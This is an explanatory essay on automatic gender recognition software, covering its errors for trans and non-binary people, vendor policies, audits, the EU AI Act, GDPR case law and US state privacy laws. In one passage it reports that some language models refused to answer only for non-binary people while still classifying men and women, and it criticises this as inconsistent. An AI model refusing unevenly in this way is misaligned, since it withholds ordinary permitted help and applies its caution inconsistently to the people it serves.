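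Adding pictures of trans men so that the software mislabels fewer of them is more likely to work, since many trans men look like other men and the right label already exists. But such pictures are hard to get. Quaresmini and Zanotti note that researchers have typically taken them from social networks without consent, and that the HRT Transgender Dataset is no longer available. Artificial faces would avoid that problem but could teach the classifier stereotypes, since image generators often give non-binary people features like purple hair.

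### Letting people correct the label

Quaresmini and Zanotti's own proposal, *Fairness Through Feedback*, is the design that shows users a prediction and gives them five seconds to correct it before the app confirms it. The prediction comes from a network trained on faces labelled "male" or "female", so the first answer is always "man" or "woman". The app accepts only "man", "woman" or "non-binary" as a correction, and keeps the prediction if the user types anything else. If Robin types "neither", or misspells "non-binary", the app could record Robin as a man. Developers can add labels, as Quaresmini and Zanotti point out, but no list will include every word people use.

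Quaresmini and Zanotti distinguish people whom a system miscategorises from people it cannot categorise. If the app calls Leila and Robin men, it miscategorises them, and they can correct the record by typing the right word. Somebody who rejects gender categories has no right word to type. The proposal explicitly sets such people aside, and it disadvantages them by treating an empty box as acceptance of the app's guess. A "record nothing" button would serve them better.

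The proposal answers the complaint that people cannot contest a classifier's guess, at least for users who notice the prompt. But the app still shows the wrong label before users can correct it. Quaresmini and Zanotti give the example of a trans man who wants strangers to see him as a man. The wrong label reminds him that they may not, and correcting it doesn't undo that.

They also think AGR's output should never decide who gets a service or an advantage, which rules out using it for Giggle's selfie check, Berlin's discounted tickets or reserved parking for women. This restriction removes the incentive to cheat, since nobody gains anything by typing a false label. But it also makes the remedy unavailable where a wrong label does the most damage. A women-only app that let every correction stand would admit anyone who said she was a woman, which it could do without a classifier.

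Corrections could also improve the classifier. Users could agree to share their picture and answer, and the developers would check the accuracy at intervals, perhaps yearly, and update the system once it was good enough for non-binary people. Quaresmini and Zanotti express the system's usefulness U at time t as

U(t) ∝ A(t) / L(t)

where A is its accuracy and L is how incomplete its list of labels has become. Usefulness grows if accuracy improves faster than the list goes out of date. They have not measured either quantity, and they assume that accuracy will keep rising as more non-binary people correct the system. Keyes's objection to the third label applies here too.

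Trans men and non-binary people would have to correct the software far more often than cis people. At the 2019 error rates, over 50 sign-ins to an app, a cis person would see a wrong label about once, a trans man about 15 times, and a non-binary person every time. Many would not bother to correct it. Only 13% of the non-binary people in the Canadian survey usually corrected people who misgendered them, though typing a word on a phone is probably easier than contradicting a colleague. An app could remember the first correction, but asking for gender on a sign-up form would achieve the same result and take the same small effort from every user.

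Sasha Costanza-Chock, a researcher then at MIT, proposed a stricter rule, according to Biometric Update's *Tech giants pressured to follow Google in removing gender labels*. Costanza-Chock said systems should label people only if they opt in, and people should be able to withdraw the labels later. Under that rule, Robin would have no label after five seconds of silence.

### Withholding the guess

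Software can also decline to guess, but this works only if the operator can manage without a label. A billboard can show a general advert, and a mall can count a visitor as "unknown". A women-only app has to admit an applicant or turn her away, so it needs other evidence. According to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs*, customers can send low-confidence predictions to human reviewers. Giggle's experience suggests that this helps little if the reviewer sees only the same picture.

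Software can be more cautious than a person about guessing gender from unclear pictures. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) used an automated system to decide whether each of 965 generated pictures of workers showed a man, and a person checked 140 of them. The system and the person agreed on 135. Most of the disagreements involved ambiguous pictures, such as one with an obscured face, where the person was more willing to guess.

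Developers can encourage such caution through the wording of a prompt. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* told vision-language models to answer only if they were sure and the picture contained visual cues, and offered "cannot tell" as an option. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* used a similar option to set aside 302,829 images in which nobody had a clearly recognisable gender.

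Abstaining in this way prevents guesses about blurred faces and people in masks. It does little for Robin in a clear photograph, where the software can assign high confidence to the wrong gender. Describing everyone as "person" avoids that error, but it doesn't answer the objection to hidden filming, because the camera still films people.

### Asking instead

Where an operator has a good reason to know people's gender, asking them is usually better. *Much Ado About Gender* (Pinney, Raj and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 598 papers on search engines and recommender systems. Of the 73 that used gender as a variable, 53 used self-reported gender or datasets where self-reporting seemed a fair assumption, and seven inferred it. So asking is already normal in a field that could often guess. But the review found no paper that properly included non-binary people, and a form with two boxes fails Robin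 just as a two-label classifier does.

Some operators use gender as a stand-in for something else they want to know. Pinney and colleagues describe a system that KFC and the Chinese technology company Baidu introduced in Beijing. It estimated customers' age, gender and "beauty" from their faces and suggested a meal. According to Baidu, it might suggest a crispy chicken hamburger, wings and a coke to a man in his early twenties, and porridge and soybean milk to a woman in her fifties. Pinney and colleagues advise against personalising anything by gender, because the method depends on stereotypes and may reinforce them. If people click on whatever the system suggests first, their clicks will seem to confirm its guess. KFC could have asked customers what they felt like eating, or suggested what they had ordered before.

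Asking people their gender is impractical when they are strangers passing through a station or long-dead subjects of archive photographs. Library cataloguers often can't ask authors either. As a compromise, the guidance that Pinney and colleagues cite lets cataloguers rely on clear statements from the author's side, such as the pronouns in an author's own biography, but not on names or photographs.

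Answering a question about gender can also expose someone. If an office of ten people publishes survey results showing one non-binary respondent, colleagues may work out who it is. A careful operator therefore lets people leave the question blank, treats them no worse if they do, and combines small groups before publishing the results. An operator that cannot offer those protections should consider whether it needs to know anyone's gender.

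### What Google, Microsoft and Amazon did

Google's Cloud Vision stopped labelling people "man" or "woman" on 19 February 2020. Google Cloud's *Vision release notes* give the reason that "a person's gender cannot be inferred by appearance", and cite the company's principle against creating or reinforcing unfair bias. Google had accepted the critics' central premise, but the change was smaller than the headlines suggested. According to VentureBeat's *Google Cloud AI removes gender labels from Cloud Vision API*, Google had never sold a gender classifier for faces, so it was only removing labels from a general image-labelling service.

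Microsoft withdrew one of the four gender classifiers that Scheuerman and colleagues had tested in 2019. It announced in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* that its Face service would stop estimating gender, age, emotion, smiles, hair, facial hair and make-up. New customers lost access on 21 June 2022, and existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to stop using these features. Most of Microsoft's detailed reasoning concerned emotion, which has no agreed definition and which people show in different ways. More generally, Microsoft said that customers could misuse predictions of sensitive attributes to stereotype people, discriminate against them or unfairly deny them services.

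The objection that appearance can't reveal gender applies to every product, but a company whose concern is misuse can keep the feature where misuse seems unlikely. Microsoft did this when it continued to use these capabilities in accessibility tools such as Seeing AI, an app that describes blind users' surroundings to them.

That exception has some merit, because an app that says only "person" gives a blind user less information than a sighted person has. But an app that says "a man" may lead the user to call Robin "sir". Describing cropped hair, earrings and a suit jacket would give the user much of the same information without assigning a gender.

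Amazon kept its classifier, and AWS's *FaceDetail*, the developer reference for face attributes, still listed predicted gender in September 2026. In *Gender*, another page of its documentation, AWS says that the predictions describe physical appearance and tells customers not to use them to determine anyone's gender identity. It gives the example of a male actor in a long-haired wig and earrings, whom the software might label female. It also recommends against using the predictions for decisions that affect a person's rights, privacy or access to services.

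When Google's change prompted calls for other companies to follow, Amazon pointed to this kind of guidance. Biometric Update remarked that the guidance raised obvious questions about the feature's purpose. The wording is fairly accurate, and a customer who followed it would not build an app like Giggle. But it is only advice, and the software will return "male" or "female" however the customer uses the answer. Customers who lost Microsoft's classifier could also switch to another supplier, such as Clarifai or Face++.

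### What general-purpose models do when asked

Customers may no longer need a dedicated service for gender recognition. *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (2024) reports a test in which general-purpose models labelled 10,954 faces from the FairFace dataset male or female. OpenAI's GPT-4o agreed with the dataset's labels on 95.9% of them, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on 94.9%, and FairFace's dedicated classifier on 94.4%. Gemini users could thus get the same "man" and "woman" labels that Google had removed from Cloud Vision four years earlier.

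Open models do much the same. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024) found that the models it tested matched human judgements of perceived gender at least 95% of the time. The paper checked for this ability before including a model because its study of bias depended on it. *FaceXBench* also counts gender prediction as a skill. For a single face, its questions offer "male", "female", "both" and "none of the above", but no way to say that the picture doesn't show the person's gender.

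These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and nobody appears to have published a similar test of the newest commercial ones. The newer evidence concerns smaller models or different tasks. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) used text-only questions to ask language models to rate how likely a man, a woman or a non-binary person was to have various physical features. Some models declined, explaining, for example, that non-binary people can have any eye shape. These models declined far more often for non-binary people than for men or women, while other models almost never declined.

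A refusal only for non-binary people is inconsistent. It correctly implies that non-binary people have no typical look, but it still lets the model classify people as men or women by their appearance. An image model that behaved this way would decline to label Robin "non-binary" but still label Robin "male". A consistent policy would be to describe what is visible in every picture and mention gender only when the person has stated it, for instance in a caption.

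### The case for keeping it in audits

The best argument for keeping some AGR is that researchers use it to find discrimination. Gender Shades needed gender labels to show that classifiers failed darker-skinned women, although people, not software, supplied those labels. Pinney and colleagues cite a Spotify study that also depended on knowing which artists were women. It found that Spotify's recommendations included a slightly higher share of female artists than users chose for themselves. When Spotify recommended more women, users tended to play more music by women later.

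The case for using automatic gender recognition (AGR) is strongest for AI-generated pictures. It matters if the doctors in an image generator's pictures almost always look like men to viewers, and these doctors have no gender identity that a label could get wrong. There is also nobody whose consent is needed or who could be exposed or upset, so most of the criticisms of AGR do not apply.

People can label small collections by hand. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) did this for pictures of hospital staff from six image generators, with 100 pictures for each combination tested. The researchers found it easy to sort the pictures by gender because the generators exaggerated sexual characteristics, and they saw no androgynous figures. They planned to vote when a surgical mask hid part of the face, but they always agreed.

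The labelling job is much bigger in *A Large Scale Analysis*, which covers 5,675,715 generated figures. At two seconds each, one person would need about a year and a half of full-time work to label them once. An auditor who only wants the overall share of women can label a random sample instead. Ten thousand figures would take less than six hours and give the share to within about one percentage point. But auditors often want a separate share for every occupation. Labelling 400 pictures for each of 1,000 occupations would take about 220 hours and give each share to within about five points, and someone would have to repeat the work for every new generator. Automatic labels therefore save real money and time, but less than they would if auditors had to label every figure.

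They can also bias the result. Let p be the true share of women in a set of pictures, t the share of women whom the software labels female, and f the share of men whom it labels female. The share it reports is

q = p × t + (1 − p) × f

In the 2019 audit, Amazon's service labelled 99.4% of the women and 4.6% of the men female. If 10% of the engineers in a collection were women, it would report 0.10 × 0.994 + 0.90 × 0.046, or about 14%. The overestimate is largest where women are rarest, which is where an auditor most needs a reliable number. An auditor who knows t and f can reverse the error:

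p = (q − f) / (t − f)

This works only if someone has measured both rates on similar pictures, so even an automatic audit needs a sample with labels from people. It also can't correct the count for non-binary people.

The case is weaker for audits of real people. Of the 20 audits in Pinney and colleagues' review, 12 used people's stated gender and only three inferred it. Researchers can often find a stated gender for well-known people. One project that tested whether search results were fair to people with Wikipedia biographies took more than 20 gender identities from the database Wikidata and grouped them as "male", "female", "third" and "unknown". It counted trans men as men and trans women as women, which respects their identities but could hide discrimination against them in particular.

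Researchers usually cannot find a stated gender for strangers in photographs from the web, so an audit of a collection like LAION-400M has to rely on perceived gender or leave gender out. Pinney and colleagues warn that public datasets for audits attach labels to individuals, even when the published results are only totals. They also warn that an audit based on guesses may show only that a system works for people who look typical of their gender. Researchers could reduce the first risk by publishing the totals and deleting the individual labels. Addressing the second requires people who have stated their gender and agreed to take part.

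### When better recognition makes people easier to target

An auditor might also want to know how often trans people appear in pictures, or how a product treats them. Software could measure this only if it could identify trans people, and anyone who wanted to find them could use it too. Thieme and colleagues quote a description of facial recognition systems as "dangerous when they fail and harmful when they work", especially in the hands of police.

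The warning applies more to some improvements than to others. A two-label classifier that gets Leila right gives her the same label as any other woman, so the label by itself does not reveal that she is trans. But a "non-binary" label can produce a list of people to single out, most of whom might not be non-binary. The pictures needed to train such systems are another risk, because a collection of trans people's faces can also be used to single them out.

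Greater accuracy can be dangerous, even with only two labels, if an operator compares the labels with official records. Suppose Leila, a trans woman, still has "M" on her passport and a border system labels her face "female". The mismatch could mark her as trans, and software that labelled trans women female more reliably would flag more women in her position. If she had "F" on her passport, the same improvement would make a false alarm less likely.

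## Whether the law treats inferred gender as sensitive

When campaigners asked the European Union to ban AGR, one danger they named was a mismatch between a face and a passport. In early 2021, the LGBT+ organisation All Out started a petition to ban automated recognition of gender and sexual orientation, together with Access Now and Reclaim Your Face, a European campaign against biometric mass surveillance. According to FairPlanet (2021), the idea came from the EU's five-year LGBTI strategy, which cited research by Keyes on the dangers of AGR. Yuri Guaiana, a campaign manager at All Out, read the passage and looked further into the subject. Keyes later signed the campaign's letter to the European Commission, which drafts EU laws.

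### The campaign for a ban

The petition on Access Now's website argues that a person's appearance, voice, movement and name do not show their gender. It also warns of possible harms. Airport staff could stop and question a traveller whom the software judged not to match the gender marker in their passport. A face scanner could keep trans people out of toilets and changing rooms. Police in repressive countries could search camera footage for people they assumed to be LGBT+. The petition names no airport or toilet where any of this has happened.

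More than 60 other organisations joined Access Now's letter to the Commission, and Daniel Leufer of Access Now told The Verge that for a society committed to human rights "the only solution is a ban". Alexandra Geese, a member of the European Parliament, wrote a second letter, signed by 33 colleagues, asking for a wider ban that would also cover the recognition of ethnicity, health and disability (Geese, 2021, *"Open Letter" to the Commission*). The petition had 30,000 signatures by then, and over 250,000 when the campaigners delivered it in June 2023, according to All Out's *Challenging AI Discrimination*.

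Some blind people use gender recognition software to learn who is around them, and some researchers use it to look for discrimination. Geese therefore went too far in telling the Thomson Reuters Foundation (2021) that the potential harm of these systems blatantly outweighed their benefits, "if they even offer any benefits". The obvious reply to the campaign is that the law should control the harmful uses and leave the others alone. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 took roughly this approach, and would have let companies classify people by sex as long as they told the people concerned.

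Leufer's side can answer that regulators usually respond to a risky product by demanding better accuracy, which cannot help Robin while there are only two labels. This argument is strongest when someone acts on the label, so whether regulation is enough depends on whether the rules cover those uses.

### What the AI Act bans

In June 2023, the European Parliament adopted a version of the AI Act that would have banned biometric categorisation by "sensitive or protected" characteristics, which was close to what the campaigners wanted. A recital, an explanatory paragraph at the start of a law, listed gender and gender identity among those characteristics. The text that the Parliament then negotiated with the EU's national governments did not include gender as a ground for a ban.

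The final Act defines biometric categorisation as assigning people to categories based on their biometric data, which includes AGR from a face. The Act exempts a feature that is ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons. A billboard can show an advert without categorising the people in front of it, so its operator could hardly rely on this exemption.

The Act's definition of biometric data is also broader than the one in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Under the GDPR, biometric data must allow or confirm the identification of a particular person. The Act's definition has no such condition, according to Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). An operator therefore can't show that the Act doesn't apply just by saying that its cameras identify nobody.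 It could still argue that it holds no personal data, which the definition requires.

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(g) of the EU AI Act has banned systems that use biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The list includes neither gender nor being trans. A company that sold software for identifying gay people by their faces would clearly break this rule. If the software identified trans people instead, a prosecutor would have to argue that being trans is a matter of someone's "sex life", which is a strained reading, or use another law.

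### Why the Commission does not consider gender high-risk

Below the bans, the Act has a category of "high-risk" systems. These remain legal, but their makers must assess the risks, show that the system is accurate enough and make human oversight possible. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, including biometric categorisation "according to sensitive or protected attributes or characteristics". Whether AGR counts as high-risk under this entry depends on what that phrase covers.

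The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) count only the traits in Article 9(1) of the GDPR as sensitive, and gender is not one of them. Two of the draft's examples of systems that are not high-risk infer gender. One uses cameras at border crossings to estimate foreigners' age and gender. The other infers customers' gender from the way they type, to personalise adverts. The table shows how this reading applies to gender and to other traits that software might infer from a face.

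| Inference | Treatment under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Race, religion, sexual orientation | Banned |
| Emotion | Banned at work and in education, with exceptions; otherwise high-risk |
| Ethnic origin, health | High-risk |
| Gender, age | Neither banned nor high-risk in itself; operators must inform people |

Vendors advertise some shop cameras as measuring age, gender and mood. The mood estimate makes such a product high-risk. If the vendor removed it, the product could still label every customer male or female with only a notice.

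The Commission's reading is based on Recital 54, which describes the high-risk systems as those that use characteristics "protected under Article 9(1)" of the GDPR. The recital is good evidence of what the lawmakers meant, but recitals are not binding, and the Annex uses the phrase "sensitive or protected". If both words refer to Article 9, "protected" is redundant. It could instead refer to the grounds on which EU law forbids discrimination, and Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights lists sex first among them. The Parliament's 2023 recital used the word in that sense.

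The Commission's narrower interpretation is more likely to be right, though a court could disagree. Article 21 also lists age, so the wider reading would make every face scanner that checks whether a customer is old enough to buy cigarettes high-risk. Lawmakers who wanted that would probably have said so. The negotiators also chose not to keep the Parliament's recital, which named gender, and this counts against the wider reading.

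A gender classifier can still be high-risk because of its use. According to the European Commission's draft, the system could fall under a separate entry in Annex III, on migration, if border officials used gender to assess the risk a traveller posed. The draft also treats connected components as one system, so a gender label that helped to select job applicants would be part of a high-risk recruitment tool. Human sign-off on the result does not change the system's risk classification.

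The eight areas in Annex III leave out some of the uses where a wrong label does the most harm. They cover "essential" private services such as credit and health insurance, but a women-only app, a gym's changing room or a discounted ticket is hard to fit under any of them. A European company could run an app with a selfie check like Giggle's without meeting any of the high-risk requirements, though discrimination law might still apply, as it did in Australia.

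### Which rules are final, and when they apply

The classification guidelines appear to be still in draft as of early December 2026. The Commission should have published them by 2 February. It released a draft for consultation on 19 May, according to *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (Duball, 2026). Secure Privacy (2026), a seller of compliance software, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. The final version will only be the Commission's opinion, though national regulators are likely to start from it.

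The high-risk rules do not apply yet either. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards for companies to follow were late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI omnibus, postponed the rules for systems in Annex III to 2 December 2027. A system already on sale by then will have to comply only if its design later changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The omnibus also added a ban on software that makes sexual images of people without their consent, but not one on inferring gender.

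Article 50(3)'s duty to inform people took effect on schedule, on 2 August 2026. The omnibus gave some companies until December to comply with Article 50, but only with its paragraph on marking AI-generated content.

### The duty to tell people

Article 50(3) requires whoever operates a biometric categorisation system to tell the people exposed to it that it is in use. In its final guidelines on Article 50, the European Commission (2026) gives age and gender classification as examples and says that the duty applies whether or not a system is high-risk. The operator has to tell everyone, including children, no later than when they are first exposed, and can use a written notice, an icon or an announcement, as long as people can notice and understand it. The Commission describes an exhibition room with a visible notice at each entrance, telling visitors that cameras capture their faces to assign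 them to an age group.

That example suggests the Commission expects the duty to cover cameras that sort visitors without naming them. Hidden cameras like those in the Canadian malls would now break EU law unless the mall put up a notice. McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small firms.

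According to the European Commission, Article 50(3) does not require operators to explain why they use a categorisation system. The notice in the exhibition room mentions age groups, but the guidelines describe the duty only as telling people that such a system is operating. A sign reading "AI categorises visitors here" might therefore be enough under the AI Act, and Robin would not learn from it that the categories were "male" and "female". Operators will usually have to say more, because the GDPR requires them to state their purposes when they handle personal data.

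Police and other authorities don't have to tell anyone they are using the system if the law allows them to use it to detect, prevent or investigate crimes, subject to safeguards. This exception covers the users the campaigners feared most, although the Act's other rules still apply to them.

The guidelines also state that giving notice does not make a system lawful, and they refer operators to data protection law for the other requirements. That law is likely to set the stricter limits on AGR.

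### When a label reveals that someone is trans

Article 9 of the GDPR forbids organisations to process certain kinds of personal data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. These are data on racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, beliefs, trade union membership, health, sex life and sexual orientation, as well as genetic data and biometric data used to identify someone. A gender label such as "male" does not appear to be any of these. If the software also makes a faceprint to recognise the same person again, Article 9 covers the faceprint but not the gender label.

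The Commission's draft classifies a system that infers travellers' gender at the border as not high-risk, on the ground that gender is not sensitive. It does not address what officials could learn by comparing the inferred gender with other records. If a traveller's passport is marked "M" and a border camera labels her "female", the two records together may suggest that she is transgender, which neither would suggest separately.

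How much a mismatch reveals depends on the software's error rate. Suppose that of 10,000 travellers, 9,900 are cis and have documents that match their gender. The other 100 are trans men and women, half of whom have updated their documents. As before, the software labels 98% of cis people and 70% of trans people correctly.

- Cis travellers with a mismatch: 9,900 × 0.02 = 198
- Trans travellers with old documents and a mismatch: 50 × 0.70 = 35
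- Trans travellers with updated documents and a mismatch: 50 × 0.30 = 15

Of the 248 people with a mismatch, 50 are trans, or about one in five. Before the comparison, an official would have had to assume a one in a hundred chance that any given traveller was trans. If the software mislabelled only 0.5% of cis travellers, it would flag about 50 of them, and about half the people it flagged would be trans. The more accurate the software is for cis people, the more likely it is that someone with a mismatch is trans.

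The EU's Court of Justice has read Article 9 broadly in cases about other kinds of data. In *OT* (C-184/20, 2022), a Lithuanian ethics commission published officials' declarations of interests online, including their partners' names. The Court held that Article 9 covers information that indirectly reveals someone's sexual orientation, as a partner's name can. In *Meta Platforms* (C-252/21, 2023), it held that Article 9 applies regardless of whether the information revealed is correct or the organisation was trying to obtain it. In *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, 2024), it treated orders for medicines as health data even though the customer might have been buying for somebody else.

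Under these rulings, a border agency could not defend itself by arguing that it collected only gender, had no interest in who was trans, or was unsure. The rulings do not settle whether being trans is on the list of sensitive data. It isn't a sexual orientation or an illness, and the World Health Organization's current classification no longer lists it among mental disorders. The most promising argument relies on the health category. A passport marked "M" and a face that software classifies as female may suggest that Leila has taken hormones or had surgery, and information about medical treatment is health data. This argument is weaker for someone who has had no treatment, and it is hard to square with the view that being trans is not a medical matter.

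A record of a mismatch therefore has a good claim to protection under Article 9 if it points to medical treatment, and an uncertain claim otherwise. A billboard's "male" label, stored with nothing to compare it with, has almost no claim. The Court has not ruled on either kind of record.

Whether being trans counts as health data also matters for the AI Act, because the Commission defines the Act's high-risk category by reference to Article 9 of the GDPR. If it does count, a system designed to find trans people through mismatches would be high-risk on the Commission's reading. A system that exposed them without being designed to would not be, because the Act classifies systems by their intended purpose, though the GDPR would apply to both.

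Protecting this data makes auditing harder, because auditors need to know which people in a test are trans to find out whether software fails them. The Act previously allowed only the makers of high-risk systems to use special categories of data to find and correct bias. The omnibus makes auditing a little easier by extending this permission to companies that make or use other AI systems, where the data is strictly necessary and under strict safeguards. The maker of an ordinary gender classifier could now use such data on those terms.

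### Two rulings on recorded gender

Data outside Article 9 must still meet the GDPR's general rules. An organisation needs a legal basis for processing it, may collect only what is necessary, and must keep it accurate. In 2025, the Court of Justice twice applied these rules to data about gender.

*Mousse* (C-394/23), decided on 9 January 2025, concerned the online ticket shop of the French railway company SNCF. Customers had to choose "Monsieur" or "Madame" before they could buy a ticket. Mousse, an anti-discrimination association, complained to the French data protection authority, which found nothing wrong with the requirement. The company argued that it needed the titles to address customers in the usual way.

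The Court held that a contract justifies collecting data only if the contract could not be properly performed without that data. A railway can carry passengers and write to them without knowing their titles, because it can use a polite greeting that fits everybody. SNCF also mentioned night trains with women-only carriages, but the Court did not accept this as a reason to ask every customer, including those travelling by day.

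A company can sometimes rely on its "legitimate interests" instead, and the Court accepted that these can include marketing. But that basis fails if the company did not tell customers what the interest was when it collected their data, if the data goes beyond what is strictly necessary, or if the customers' rights outweigh the interest. In weighing those rights, the Court singled out the risk of discrimination on grounds of gender identity.

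*Deldits* (C-247/23), decided on 13 March 2025, concerned an Iranian trans man whom Hungary had recognised as a refugee in 2014. He had supported his asylum claim with medical certificates stating that he was trans, but the asylum authority registered him as female. In 2022 he asked it to correct the entry under Article 16 of the GDPR, which gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected. The authority refused because he had not proved that he had undergone surgery.

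The Court held that whether data is accurate depends on the purpose of collecting it. If the register's purpose was to identify him, the entry would appear to refer to the gender he lives in, not the one assigned at birth. The authority had to correct an inaccurate entry even though Hungarian law offered no procedure for changing one's legal gender. The authority could ask for relevant and sufficient evidence, but not for proof of surgery.

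### From recorded gender to guessed gender

In *Mousse* the customers stated their own titles, and in *Deldits* officials wrote the gender entry, so neither case involved software that guesses gender. Applying the rulings to AGR is an inference that no court has confirmed.

If, under *Mousse*, a company may not insist on asking customers their gender to personalise its messages, it is hard to see why it could use a camera to infer it for the same purpose. The camera is more intrusive and less accurate than a form, and the company could show everyone the same advert instead. A hidden camera would also fail the first condition for legitimate interests, because the company would not have told customers anything. The risk of discrimination is at least as great as with a form, since trans people are far more likely than cis people to be mislabelled.

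An operator could reply that a customer who freely agreed to having their gender guessed would be in a different position, because SNCF made its question compulsory and nothing in the ruling stops a company from asking an optional one. It could also reply that SNCF knew its customers' names, while a billboard that deletes everything within a second may not be processing personal data about anyone identifiable. This second reply is stronger for a count of men and women than for the moment when the camera films a recognisable face.

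*Deldits* suggests that a wrong guess is inaccurate data if the operator stores it as the customer's gender. Leila could then demand that a shop change "male" to "female" in her account. The shop could ask for reasonable evidence, but it would have little reason to doubt her word when its own evidence was one picture and a score. If the shop had labelled the field "gender as estimated from appearance", it could reply that the entry accurately recorded an estimate. That defence would fail once the shop used the field to decide how to address her or which department to show her, because it would then be treating the estimate as her gender.

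Robin's position is less clear. The Hungarian case was about moving a man from one existing category to the other, and the Court did not say that a register must offer a third category. Robin could argue that "male" is inaccurate and that the shop should delete it, which would at least stop the shop from using the label. But an operator that cannot tell which entry is Robin's generally doesn't have to identify it.

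### American privacy laws

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. The best-known state law on biometrics, the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, covers face measurements regardless of what a company infers from them. It requires companies to give written notice and obtain a written release before they collect a scan of someone's "face geometry". People can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it was reckless. However, in *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that the law does not cover numerical face data that cannot identify anyone. A company that only estimates gender and keeps no data could use the same defence.

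Some newer state laws deal with gender identity more directly than the GDPR does. Oregon's privacy law, passed in 2023, lists "status as transgender or nonbinary" as sensitive data, and companies need consent to process it. Delaware's law of the same year has a similar entry. A record that showed Leila to be trans would therefore be sensitive in Oregon, and nobody would have to argue that it concerned hormones or health. If a company's software labelled Robin "non-binary", that label would also be sensitive data and the company would need consent to process it. Nearly all such software would instead wrongly label Robin "male" or "female", and neither label is on the list.
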